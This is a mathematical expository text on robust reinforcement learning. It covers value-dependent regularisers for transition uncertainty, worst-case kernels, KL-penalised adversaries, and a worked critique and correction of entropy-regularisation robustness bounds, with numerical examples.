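Theorem 2 of Derman and colleagues extends their rule for reward errors to transition errors. Write every kernel in the set as the nominal kernel $P_0$ plus a deviation $D$, with a separate set of deviations $\mathcal{D}_s$ for each state. As before, the rewards in state $s$ are the nominal rewards plus a deviation $\rho$ from a set $\mathcal{R}_s$. The robust value function of a policy is still the largest function $v$ that satisfies $v\le T^\pi_P v$ for every model in the set. One update under an altered model equals the nominal update plus

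$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\rho(a)+\gamma\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a|s)\,D(s'|a)\,v(s').$$

The inequality has to hold for the worst $\rho$ and the worst $D$. The adversary chooses them independently, so each contributes its own support function:

$$v(s)\le(T^\pi v)(s)-\sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(-\pi_s)-\sigma_{\mathcal{D}_s}(-\gamma\,v\cdot\pi_s).$$

Here $T^\pi$ is the nominal update, and $v\cdot\pi_s$ is the table of products $v(s')\pi(a|s)$ for every next state $s'$ and action $a$. The last term is the value-dependent regulariser.

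Corollary 2 works it out for balls. Suppose that the squared reward errors in state $s$ sum to at most $(\alpha^r_s)^2$, and the squared errors in all the transition probabilities out of $s$ sum to at most $(\alpha^P_s)^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest possible sum of products between a list of errors and a list of weights is the norm of the errors times the norm of the weights. The table of products has norm $\|v\|\,\|\pi_s\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The whole penalty is therefore

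$$\Omega_v(\pi_s)=\|\pi_s\|\,\bigl(\alpha^r_s+\gamma\,\alpha^P_s\,\|v\|\bigr).$$

The factor $\|\pi_s\|$ is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and $1/\sqrt{|A|}$ for a uniform one. The penalty therefore favours policies that randomise over actions, and the factor in brackets determines how strongly.

### The twice-regularised update and its radius

Subtracting this penalty from the nominal update gives what Derman and colleagues call the twice-regularised Bellman operator, since it regularises both the policy and the value:

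$$(T^{\pi,R^2}v)(s)=(T^\pi v)(s)-\|\pi_s\|\,\bigl(\alpha^r_s+\gamma\,\alpha^P_s\,\|v\|\bigr).$$

We can find the best policy by repeatedly maximising the right-hand side over the action probabilities in each state. This replaces the search for a worst kernel with a formula. But $v$ now appears inside a norm as well as in the average over next states, so the usual proof of convergence needs an extra condition.

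Let two guesses at $v$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. The nominal parts of their updates differ by at most $\gamma d$. The norms of the two guesses differ by at most $\sqrt{|S|}\,d$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, so the penalties differ by at most $\gamma\alpha^P_s\sqrt{|S|}\,d$. The update is a contraction if the two together come to less than $d$:

$$\gamma\bigl(1+\alpha^P_s\sqrt{|S|}\bigr)<1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha^P_s<\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\sqrt{|S|}}.$$

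With three states and a discount factor of 0.9, the radius must stay below 0.064. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 lowers the limit to 0.0058, and also increasing the number of states to 10,000 lowers it to about 0.0001.

Derman and colleagues attribute the tightening to the longer horizon, which leaves less room for uncertainty about the model. The derivation points to a more specific cause, which is that the ball doesn't require the altered probabilities for an action to sum to 1. Their sum can reach $1+\alpha^P_s\sqrt{|S|}$, in which case future value is multiplied by more than 1 at every step. The discount factor has to offset this growth, and it can offset very little when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

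A second condition ensures that raising $v$ never lowers the update. Derman and colleagues write it as an upper limit on the radius, given by a minimum over pairs of unit vectors, and call its interpretation unclear. The entries of a non-negative unit vector sum to at least 1, so this limit equals the smallest nominal transition probability out of the state. In the three-state example from the first section, the start state never leads back to itself, so the smallest probability is 0 and the radius must be 0.

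### Kernels whose probabilities sum to 1

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, called this uncertainty set unrealistic. They added the missing condition that, for each action, the errors in the transition probabilities must sum to zero, so any probability lost by one next state is gained by others.

The condition changes the penalty. If the errors $D(\cdot|a)$ sum to zero, then adding the same constant to every state's value leaves $\sum_{s'}D(s'|a)v(s')$ unchanged. One may therefore subtract any constant $w$ from $v$ before applying the inequality for norms, and the best choice of $w$ gives the tightest bound. The norm of the values gives way to a measure of their spread,

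$$\kappa_q(v)=\min_w\|v-w\mathbf{1}\|_q,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones and $\|x\|_q=(\sum_i|x_i|^q)^{1/q}$. The result covers a family of sets, the $L_p$ balls, in which the errors in state $s$ have $p$-norm at most $\alpha_s$ for rewards and $\beta_s$ for transitions. The number $q$ satisfies $1/p+1/q=1$. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the robust update for a fixed policy is

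$$(T^\pi_{\mathcal U}v)(s)=(T^\pi v)(s)-\bigl(\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\,\kappa_q(v)\bigr)\,\|\pi_s\|_q.$$

For $p=2$, the spread is the square root of the sum of the values' squared deviations from their mean. For $p=1$, it is half the gap between the highest and lowest values.

The two penalties can differ widely. Under the nominal model of the three-state example, with $p=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.9$, always taking action 1 gives the start, good and bad states values of 3.79, 4.41 and 3.41. The norm of these values is 6.74 and their spread is 0.71, so for the same radius the first formula's penalty for transition errors is more than nine times as large. With $\gamma=0.99$, the norm rises to 69 but the spread stays at 0.71. Adding a positive constant to every reward also increases the norm without changing the spread, even though it cannot change which policy is best.

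In an sa-rectangular version, each action has its own radii $\alpha_{s,a}$ and $\beta_{s,a}$. The penalty is then the average of $\alpha_{s,a}+\gamma\beta_{s,a}\kappa_q(v)$ over the policy, and some single action is always optimal.

### Which sets contain only valid probabilities?

A transition kernel's probabilities must sum to 1 and never be negative. At any positive radius, the ball used by Derman and colleagues includes values that don't sum to 1, and it includes negative values whenever the radius exceeds the smallest nominal probability. Kumar and colleagues require the values to sum to 1 and assume a radius small enough to keep them from being negative. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that designers tend to drop this assumption in practice, and adds that the set may then include "absurd models" and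 make policies needlessly conservative.

A small example shows how conservative this is. Take one action with two possible next states, a discount factor of 0.8 and an $L_2$ radius of 0.177. If the errors sum to zero, the adversary can move up to 0.125 of probability from one state to the other. The table gives the discounted value of the next state, excluding any immediate reward.

| Values of the next states | Nominal probability of the first | Nominal model | Worst case, any errors in the ball | Worst case, errors sum to zero | Worst case, valid probabilities only |
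|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.5 | 8.00 | 5.17 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.5 | 8.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 20 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 | −2.03 | −1.20 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the next state makes no difference, but the norm formula still deducts 2. Its worst kernel removes probability without putting it anywhere else, as if the process sometimes stopped and lost all later reward. In the third row, the zero-sum formula also gives an impossible answer. It moves 0.125 of probability out of a state that has only 0.05, which gives a value below that of either next state.

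The guarantee still holds under either error, because the solution $v$ of the penalised equation satisfies $v\le T^\pi_P v$ for every genuine kernel $P$ in the ball. So $v$ is a lower bound on the policy's value under each of those kernels, though perhaps a very low one. But the errors do harm the choice of policy, because training then guards against events that cannot happen.

Kumar and colleagues forbid errors on transitions with a nominal probability of zero so that, for example, a robot that moves one cell at a time does not have to plan for jumping across the grid. By the same argument as before, the relevant spread is then taken over only the states reachable from $s$, so it can differ from state to state.

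### One state with action values 10 and 9

Suppose that two actions have nominal values of 10 and 9 and that the weight on the policy norm, $\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\kappa_2(v)$, is 2. The best policy maximises

$$10x+9(1-x)-2\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2},$$

where $x$ is the probability of the first action. Always taking the first action guarantees $10-2=8.00$. Tossing a fair coin guarantees 8.09.

Theorem 3 of Kumar and colleagues gives the optimum without a search over policies. For $p=2$ and weight $\sigma$, the optimal robust value $u$ of the state solves

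$$\sum_{a:\,Q(s,a)\ge u}\bigl(Q(s,a)-u\bigr)^2=\sigma^2.$$

Here $(10-u)^2+(9-u)^2=4$, so $u=9.5-\sqrt{1.75}\approx8.18$. Each action's probability is proportional to its margin over $u$. The margins are 1.823 and 0.823, so the first action has probability 0.689.

Against this policy, the worst model lowers each action's value by its margin, 1.823 for the first and 0.823 for the second, which leaves both at 8.18. The equal values resemble the indifference condition for reward errors, but here the adversary can produce them by changing only the transitions. For example, suppose both actions lead with probability 0.5 to a state with value 20 and otherwise to one with value 0, the immediate rewards are 2 and 1, and the discount factor and radius are those in the table above. The action values are then 10 and 9, and the weight is 2. The worst kernel reduces the probability of reaching the valuable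 state to 0.386 under the first action and 0.449 under the second.

Kumar, Derman and their co-authors prove that the worst kernel for these balls always shifts probability from high-value states to low-value ones. The shift follows the same pattern for every state and action, and only its size varies. In an s-rectangular $L_2$ ball, the shift is larger for actions that the policy takes more often. This result gives a formula for the gradient of the robust return, which a designer can compute from the nominal kernel. The formula includes a correction for the different states that the policy would visit under the worst kernel. Estimating this correction from samples without bias is still an open problem, because it involves starting "probabilities" that can be negative.

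The best degree of randomness also depends on the shape of the ball. In the next table, the weight stays at 2 and only $p$ changes.

| Limit on the errors in a state | Best policy in general | Probability of the first action | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors ($p=1$) | Equal probabilities for the top few actions | 0.5 | 8.50 |
| Sum of squared errors ($p=2$) | Probabilities proportional to the margin over $u$ | 0.689 | 8.18 |
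| Largest single error ($p=\infty$) | Always the best action | 1 | 8.00 |

Mixing the two actions helps most when the limit is on the sum of absolute errors, because any error the adversary applies to one action leaves less for the other. If the limit is instead on the largest error, the adversary can harm both actions fully at once, so mixing does not help.

### Why no single temperature fits every state

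In the example, entropy regularisation at a temperature of 1.26 would also give the first action a probability of 0.689, but that temperature is right only for this state. If only the gap between the values of the two next states changes, and their average stays at 10, the action values remain 10 and 9. The immediate rewards, transition probabilities, discount factor and radius are all unchanged.

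| Values of the next states | Weight on the policy norm | Best probability of the first action | Guarantee | Temperature with the same probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 1 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 15 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 20 and 0 | 2 | 0.689 | 8.18 | 1.26 |
| 30 and −10 | 4 | 0.590 | 6.72 | 2.75 |

Entropy regularisation treats these four states identically, because it uses only the action values and the temperature. Fixing the temperature at 1.26 loses 0.31 in the first state, where there is nothing to guard against, 0.07 in the second and 0.05 in the fourth. These losses are modest for a single decision, but they recur each time the process returns to such a state. The entropy-regularised return also doesn't reveal the policy's worst case. In the last row, that return is about 10.5, including the entropy bonus, while the same policy's worst case is 6.67.

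The weight also changes during training because it depends on $v$, which the algorithm is still estimating. So a temperature chosen at the start can become wrong even for a single state.

With more than two actions, adjusting the temperature in each state would still not reproduce the robust policy. In the example with weight 2, a third action with a value of 5 would fall below the threshold of 8.18, so the robust policy would never take it. The softmax policy at temperature 1.26 would take it about 1.3 per cent of the time, and at any positive temperature a softmax policy takes every action sometimes. Kumar and colleagues call the robust optimum a threshold policy to mark this difference.

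### Solving the problem with valid probabilities only

When the uncertainty set contains only valid distributions, the support function in Theorem 2 is still the exact regulariser, but it seldom has a simple formula, so an algorithm has to compute the worst case at each update. Ho and colleagues do this for sets with one deviation budget per state.

When the uncertainty set is convex, a state's value is the same whether the policy or the adversary chooses first. The method therefore has the adversary choose the transitions first. The policy then takes the best action, so the adversary must bring every action's value down to the same level. The algorithm tries a level $u$ and finds, for each action, the smallest deviation from its nominal distribution that lowers its value to $u$. The level is too low if these deviations add up to more than the budget, and too high if they add up to less.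 It finds the right level by repeatedly halving the interval of possible levels.

In the example with action values 10 and 9, this gives the same equation as Kumar and colleagues. Lowering both action values to $u$ uses up the budget exactly when $(10-u)^2+(9-u)^2=4$. The two methods can differ near the edge of the valid range. When the valuable state has a probability of only 0.05, no valid distribution lowers the value below 0, and the search stops there.

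With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, one ordinary Bellman update of all states takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations. Leaving aside a factor that depends on the desired accuracy, Ho and colleagues' methods take $|A||S|^2\log|S|$ for a budget of weighted absolute errors, compared with $|A||S|^3\log|S|$ for the best earlier method. They take $|A||S|^2\log|A|$ for KL budgets and $|A||S|^3$ for weighted squared errors. For problems small enough to list every state, there is little computational reason to accept invalid kernels. The penalty formulas are more useful when nobody can write down the kernel, because an algorithm can estimate the spread of values from samples.

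The budget form cannot express some s-rectangular sets. In the three-state example, one unknown $p$ governs both actions, and no sum of separate deviations captures that link. General convex methods still apply to this example. Grand-Clément also shows that if the possible transitions out of a state vary along $k$ independent directions, some optimal policy mixes at most $k+1$ actions in that state. With a single unknown $p$, mixing two actions is enough, however many are available.

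Robust value iteration repeats the update until the values barely change. For a compact, convex s-rectangular set of valid kernels, once an update changes no state's value by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, the current values are within $\epsilon$ of the optimal robust values. The robust value of the policy computed from them is then at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below optimal in any state. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$ that bound is 0.18, so a designer who wants a certificate should subtract the error or evaluate the final policy separately. Robust policy iteration instead evaluates each policy exactly before improving it. Each evaluation requires solving a Markov decision process from the adversary's side, so every round takes more computation.

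### Two meanings of KL regularisation

"KL-regularised" can refer to two different objectives. The KL penalty in the previous section applies to the policy's action probabilities. In another literature, an adversary may choose any transition kernel but is penalised according to the KL divergence between that kernel and the nominal one.

For one state and action, let the adversary pay $\lambda$ per unit of KL divergence. Its best choice leads to the value

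$$\min_P\Bigl[\sum_{s'}P(s')v(s')+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)\Bigr]=-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}P_0(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}.$$

This also follows from the identity behind the softmax policy, with next states in place of actions and $-v$ in place of $Q$. The right-hand side is the entropic risk measure, and objectives built on it are called risk-sensitive. It weights next states exponentially, so bad ones count for more than their probability alone would give them. The measure approaches the ordinary average as $\lambda$ grows very large, and the value of the worst next state that the nominal model allows as $\lambda$ falls to zero.

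Suppose that the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and that $\lambda=5$. The nominal average is 9. The penalised value is

$$-5\log\bigl(0.9\,e^{-2}+0.1\bigr)\approx7.53.$$

The adversary reaches it by raising the probability of the bad state to 0.45, which lowers the average to 5.49 and incurs a penalty of 2.04.

For every distribution $P$, the average value plus the adversary's penalty, $5\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)$, is at least 7.53. Any distribution within a KL divergence of 0.1 from the nominal one therefore has an average value of at least $7.53-0.5=7.03$. The 7.53 is not itself a worst-case value, because it includes the penalty.

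The exact minimum under that hard limit is 7.43, at a distribution that gives the bad state a probability of about 0.257. The penalised formula gives the same value when the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is chosen to make the bound as high as possible, here $\lambda\approx8.8$. Grand-Clément shows that, in general, the best bound over all coefficients equals the exact worst case (the entropic value at risk). A fixed coefficient still gives a valid lower bound, but the best coefficient depends on the values of the next states, so it may differ from state to state, as the temperature does.

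Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, extend the calculation to many steps. The value function of a policy solves

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Bigl[r(s,a)-\gamma\lambda\log\sum_{s'}P_0(s'|s,a)\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\Bigr].$$

This update is provably a contraction, and its solution $V$ is the lowest total of return plus KL penalties that the adversary can bring about. If the kernel stays within a KL divergence of $\epsilon$ from the nominal one for every state and action, the penalties total at most $\gamma\lambda\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The policy's return is therefore at least $V$ minus that amount, even if the kernel changes from step to step. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the deduction is 4.5. The bound does not cover transitions to which the nominal model gives zero probability, because any kernel that allows one has an infinite KL divergence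 from the nominal kernel.

A KL penalty on the policy's divergence from a uniform reference spreads the policy's choices across actions. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, and some deterministic policy is optimal. The weights on the two kinds of KL term also work in opposite directions, since a higher temperature on the policy penalty enlarges the set of reward changes that the guarantee covers, whereas a higher weight $\lambda$ on the other term weakens the adversary.

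Suppose the example with values 10 and 0 has only one available action. The policy must then match its reference, so the KL penalty on the policy is zero and the regularised value is the nominal average of 9 at every temperature. Changing the transitions to ones within a KL divergence of 0.1 from the nominal ones can still lower the average to 7.43.

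## Can entropy regularisation alone guarantee performance under changed transitions?

Entropy regularisation alone cannot, in general, guarantee performance under changed transitions. An entropy-regularised policy chooses between actions based on their nominal values, but two actions with nearly equal nominal values can have very different values once the transitions change.

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action 1 leads to an end state with a reward of 1. Under the nominal kernel, action 2 leads to an end state with a reward of 0.9, but the uncertainty set includes kernels under which it leads to a disaster state, with a reward of −100, with probability up to 0.1. The reward of each state is fixed.

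The greedy policy always takes action 1, so it earns 1 under every kernel in the set. At temperature 1, the entropy-regularised policy takes action 2 with probability $1/(1+e^{0.1})\approx0.475$. Under the worst kernel, action 2 is worth $0.9\times0.9-0.1\times100=-9.19$, so the entropy-regularised policy earns $0.525-0.475\times9.19\approx-3.84$.

| Temperature | Probability of action 2 | Return under the nominal kernel | Guaranteed return |
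|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.97 | −1.74 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.95 | −3.84 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.95 | −4.07 |

More regularisation lowers the guarantee throughout. Yet with a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, which gives the same policy at temperature 1, the guarantee against reward changes is about 0.95. The −100 does not appear in the softmax formula because the nominal transitions never lead to the disaster state.

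A more cautious reference policy would help. If it takes action 2 1 per cent of the time, the KL-regularised policy at temperature 1 takes it 0.9 per cent of the time and guarantees 0.91. But the caution then comes from the reference policy, whose designer must already have had a reason to avoid action 2.

### A lower bound with a different training reward

Eysenbach and Levine nevertheless state a guarantee for changed transitions, their Theorem 4.2. It applies to episodes of $N$ steps without discounting, in which every reward is positive. To protect the return on a reward $r$, the designer trains on a different, "pessimistic" reward:

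$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1N\log r(s,a)+H\bigl(P_0(\cdot|s,a)\bigr).$$

The logarithm gives low rewards more influence. The second term is the entropy of the next state under the nominal kernel $P_0$. It favours actions with unpredictable outcomes, which should be harder for an adversary to exploit. To compute it, the designer has to know how random the transitions are. If they are equally random everywhere, the term is constant and the designer can leave it out.

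The uncertainty set contains every kernel $P$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P_0}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^N\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{P_0(s'|s_t,a)}{P(s'|s_t,a)}\Bigr]\le\epsilon.$$

The expression is large when a transition is much rarer under $P$ than under the nominal kernel. The limit applies to an average over the states the policy visits, as in Eysenbach and Levine's set for rewards. By Lemma 4.3, $\epsilon$ is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode. They conclude that a higher temperature enlarges the set.

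Let $J(\pi)$ be the entropy-regularised return on the pessimistic reward, at temperature 1 and under the nominal kernel. The theorem then states that, for some $\epsilon$ larger than the policy's entropy, every kernel in the set satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^N r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\ \ge\ N\,e^{J(\pi)}.$$

(The printed theorem has the entropy-regularised return on the left, but the proof bounds the ordinary return.)

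### A test with constant reward

Let every reward be 1. Every policy then earns exactly $N$ under every kernel, so no valid lower bound can exceed $N$.

Now suppose the policy is uniform over $|A|$ actions and the nominal kernel is uniform over $|S|$ next states. At each step, the pessimistic reward is $\log|S|$ and the policy's entropy is $\log|A|$. So $J(\pi)=N\log(|S||A|)$, and the theorem's lower bound is $N(|S||A|)^N$. With two states, two actions and one step, the bound is 4, but the return is 1. With ten steps, the bound is over 10 million and the return is 10. Adding the policy's entropy to the left side of the inequality raises these returns to only 1.69 and 16.9.

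In the example, the set includes the nominal kernel. When $P=P_0$, every ratio is 1, so each step contributes $\log(|S||A|)$, and the nominal kernel belongs to the set if $\epsilon$ is at least $N\log(|S||A|)$. Lemma 4.3 gives exactly this value of $\epsilon$, which puts the nominal kernel on the boundary of the set. No kernel in the example has a smaller divergence than the nominal one, so any smaller $\epsilon$ would exclude every kernel, and the inequality holds only when the set is empty.

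### The missing term

The proof begins soundly. It writes the return under an altered kernel as an average over trajectories from the nominal kernel, each weighted by how much more likely the altered kernel makes it. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Using this fact twice gives

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_t r\Bigr]\ \ge\ \log N+\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P_0}\Bigl[\frac1N\sum_t\log r\Bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P_0}\Bigl[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}_t(P_0\|P)\Bigr].$$

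Here $\mathrm{KL}_t(P_0\|P)$ is the KL divergence between the two kernels' probabilities for the next state, given the state and action at step $t$. The last term is therefore the total divergence along the policy's path. The inequality still holds when some trajectories have zero probability under the nominal kernel, because all rewards are positive and these trajectories can only add to the return.

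In the next step, Eysenbach and Levine replace the limit $\epsilon$ with a penalty on the adversary. With the right penalty weight, the same kernel solves both problems, but the penalised value is higher by $\epsilon$. The error is that the proof uses the penalised value without subtracting $\epsilon$. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, remark that earlier work on these sets neglected either the temperature or the adversary's budget.

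The theorem on reward changes has the same mistake, which can be fixed by setting $\epsilon=0$. Doing so in the theorem on transition changes would make the set empty, because every valid kernel has a divergence of at least $\log|A|$ per step.

The repair is to keep the term. In each state, the inequality from the direct proof for reward changes gives

$$\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a|s)P_0(s'|s,a)\log\frac{P_0(s'|s,a)}{P(s'|s,a)}\ \le\ \log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{P_0(s'|s,a)}{P(s'|s,a)}-H(\pi(\cdot|s))-\sum_a\pi(a|s)H(P_0(\cdot|s,a)).$$

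Adding this up over the episode and substituting it into the first inequality gives, for every kernel in the set,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_t r\Bigr]\ \ge\ N\,e^{J(\pi)-\epsilon}.$$

In the constant-reward test, the corrected bound at $\epsilon=N\log(|S||A|)$ is exactly $N$, as it should be.

The correction also changes what the theorem implies about temperature. If the designer fixes $\epsilon$ in advance, a policy with more entropy has a higher bound, other things being equal. But if $\epsilon$ grows with the policy's entropy, as in Lemma 4.3, subtracting it cancels the entropy in $J(\pi)$ and leaves the first inequality, which does not include the policy's entropy.

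### What the corrected bound covers

When every transition is possible, the designer needs a budget of at least $\log(|S||A|)$ per step to include the nominal kernel. The entropy of the policy and the kernel can fully offset this budget only if both are uniform. Any shortfall reduces the bound, and the reductions multiply across steps. With two actions, a policy that takes one of them 90 per cent of the time divides the bound by about 1.44 at each step, and by about $10^{16}$ over 100 steps.

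The pessimistic reward pushes the policy towards choosing actions uniformly. It weights the logarithm of the reward by $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of steps in an episode, but leaves the entropy at full weight. This is equivalent to using a temperature of $N$ on the log reward. Suppose two actions always give rewards of 2 and 1 and have no effect on the next state. The policy that maximises $J$ takes the better action two-thirds of the time in a one-step episode, but only 50.2 per cent of the time in a 100-step episode.

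The set is also not centred on the nominal kernel. If an action leads to two states with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the kernel with the smallest divergence has probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which are proportional to the square roots of the nominal ones. Eysenbach and Levine give a more extreme example, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise. They calculate that a kernel with the same variance as the nominal one has infinite divergence, so the set excludes the nominal kernel at every budget and admits only noisier ones. The correction that Brekelmans and colleagues made for rewards corresponds here to subtracting $\log(|S||A|)$ from the divergence at each step.

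Even so, the corrected bound shows a kind of transition change against which entropy helps. Return to the decision with the disaster state, but now let either action fail, with probabilities $f_1$ and $f_2$ that share one budget:

$$\frac1{1-f_1}+\frac1{1-f_2}\le\frac{19}{9}.$$

This set is a version of Eysenbach and Levine's that does not depend on the policy, with $\epsilon=\log(19/9)\approx0.75$. The adversary can make one action fail 10 per cent of the time, or both fail about 5 per cent of the time. The bound requires positive rewards, so we add 101 to every reward before applying it and subtract 101 from the result.

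| Policy | Guarantee if only action 2 can fail | Guarantee if either can fail | Corrected bound if either can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.00 | −9.10 | −52.68 |
| Entropy-regularised, temperature 1 | −3.84 | −4.42 | −4.53 |

When the two actions share a budget, the regularised policy has the better worst case, and the corrected bound is only 0.11 below that worst case. Mixing helps in this s-rectangular set because damage to one action leaves less of the budget for the other. When only action 2 can fail, entropy regularisation produces the same policy, but mixing now exposes it to a failure it could have avoided by always taking action 1.

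Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set differs from the usual ones, such as those with a KL limit, and that entropy regularisation may not protect against the usual ones. The table gives an example in its first column, where the set is sa-rectangular. Every such set has an optimal deterministic policy.

### Entropy of the visited states

Ashlag and colleagues obtain a cleaner bound from another kind of entropy. State entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its visits over the states, rather than its choices over the actions. Let $d_P(s)$ be the discounted share of visits to state $s$ under kernel $P$, scaled so that the shares sum to 1. Their Theorem 3.3 states that, for positive rewards,

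$$(1-\gamma)\,R(\pi,P)\ \ge\ \exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P_0}[\log r]+\tau\bigl(H(d_{P_0})-\log|S|\bigr)-\epsilon\Bigr)$$

for every kernel $P$ with

$$\tau\log\Bigl(\frac1{|S|}\sum_s\Bigl(\frac{d_{P_0}(s)}{d_P(s)}\Bigr)^{1/\tau}\Bigr)\le\epsilon.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the discounted return into an average reward, and the average of $\log r$ uses the same discounted shares. The proof uses reweighting and then a logarithm, as Eysenbach and Levine's does, but it keeps the budget and divides by the number of states. The nominal kernel therefore has zero divergence and belongs to the set at every budget. With a constant reward of 1, the right-hand side is at most 1, so the theorem passes the test.

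Ashlag and colleagues show that adding a policy-entropy bonus at the same temperature leaves the uncertainty set unchanged and lowers the bound, unless the policy is uniform. A changed kernel alters how often a policy visits each state, but not what the policy does there, so the extra term allows for a loss that cannot occur. For a deterministic policy choosing among four actions at a temperature of 1, the term divides the bound by four. The researchers do not claim that either bound is tight, and they add that policy entropy may still help in some settings, as it often did in their experiments.

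### Why bounds through a logarithm are loose

In the three-state example from the first section, two of the states have a reward of 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so Ashlag and colleagues' lower bound is 0 for every policy, which we already knew because no reward is negative.

Adding 1 to every reward avoids this. With $\gamma=0.9$, every policy then earns a discounted total of at least 10 under any kernel. Suppose $p=0.8$ in the nominal model and $p$ falls to 0.2 for both actions. The table gives discounted totals for a temperature of 1 and the smallest budget that includes the changed kernel.

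| Policy | Return at $p=0.8$ | Return at $p=0.2$ | State-entropy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 13.79 | 10.95 | 6.27 |
| Coin toss | 12.37 | 12.37 | 10.89 |

The coin-tossing policy visits each state equally often at every $p$, so a budget of zero is enough and its bound exceeds the obvious floor of 10. For the policy that always takes action 1, the bound is far below that floor, and no temperature can raise it to 10. Using the exact KL divergence between the two visit distributions, the best this proof method allows, raises the bound only to 8.77.

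Two steps in the proof cause the loss. One is the average of logarithms, which gives low rewards great weight even when the kernel has not changed. If a policy receives a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 0.001 otherwise, its average reward is 0.90, but the exponential of its average log reward is 0.50.

The other step turns the change in transitions into a factor that multiplies the whole return. A factor of 0.7 removes 30 per cent of the return, including reward the policy would collect under any kernel. Adding a large constant to all rewards therefore increases the estimated loss, although the true loss stays the same. When the reward is constant, the true loss is zero, but the first inequality still deducts a percentage for every change in the kernel.

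### No exact equality without the rewards

For reward changes, KL regularisation gives more than a bound, since the regularised return equals the worst case. Ashlag and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 rules out such an equality for transitions. Let $\Omega(\pi,P_0)$ be any regulariser that depends only on the policy and the nominal kernel and is not zero everywhere. Then there is no uncertainty set of kernels, even one that varies with the policy and the nominal kernel, for which

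$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}(P_0,\pi)}(1-\gamma)R(\pi,P)=(1-\gamma)R(\pi,P_0)+\Omega(\pi,P_0)$$

holds for every reward function.

The proof uses the constant-reward test. If every reward equals $c$, the average reward is $c$ under every kernel, so the equation becomes $c=c+\Omega(\pi,P_0)$ and $\Omega(\pi,P_0)$ must be zero. This holds for every policy and nominal kernel, so $\Omega$ is zero everywhere, which contradicts the assumption. The argument applies to policy entropy, state entropy, any combination of the two, and a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. It does not depend on rectangularity.

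The theorem does not rule out regularisers that depend on the rewards, such as the value-dependent regularisers of the previous section, which depend on them through the value function. For example, Kumar and colleagues' penalty for transition errors is zero when the reward is constant.

The theorem does not exclude lower bounds either, though a similar argument limits them. If some kernel in the set changes how often the policy visits some state, there is a reward function for which that kernel lowers the return. Multiplying this reward function by 1,000 makes the drop in return 1,000 times as large but leaves $\Omega(\pi,P_0)$ unchanged. So subtracting a fixed amount from the return cannot give a lower bound that is valid for all reward functions. The logarithmic bounds avoid this problem because they multiply the return instead of subtracting from it.

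If the designer knows the range of the rewards, subtracting a fixed amount from the nominal return can give a lower bound on the worst-case return. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the adversary move at most $\delta$ of the probability for each state and action. The values of any two next states differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the adversary can lower the return by at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in one step and $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ over the whole process. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, the return falls by at most 0.9, out of a possible 10. The amount subtracted is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest lower bound is the one with the highest nominal return, regardless of its entropy.

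### Entropy and rare disasters

Entropy regularisation can also increase the risk of very low returns even when the transitions do not change. A common measure of this risk is conditional value at risk, the average return over a given percentage of worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 per cent. By Ashlag and colleagues' Theorem 4.2, for every temperature and every such percentage, there is a problem where the entropy-regularised policy has a lower conditional value at risk than the unregularised one, by an arbitrarily large margin. The result holds for both policy entropy and state entropy.

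The construction has a safe action and a gamble with a slightly lower average return. For instance, suppose action 1 always returns 1, while action 2 returns −100 with probability 0.1 and about 12.11 otherwise, averaging 0.9. The greedy policy takes action 1, so its worst 10 per cent of outcomes average 1. At temperature 1, the regularised policy takes the gamble 47.5 per cent of the time, so it loses 100 in 4.75 per cent of cases and its worst 10 per cent of outcomes average about −47.

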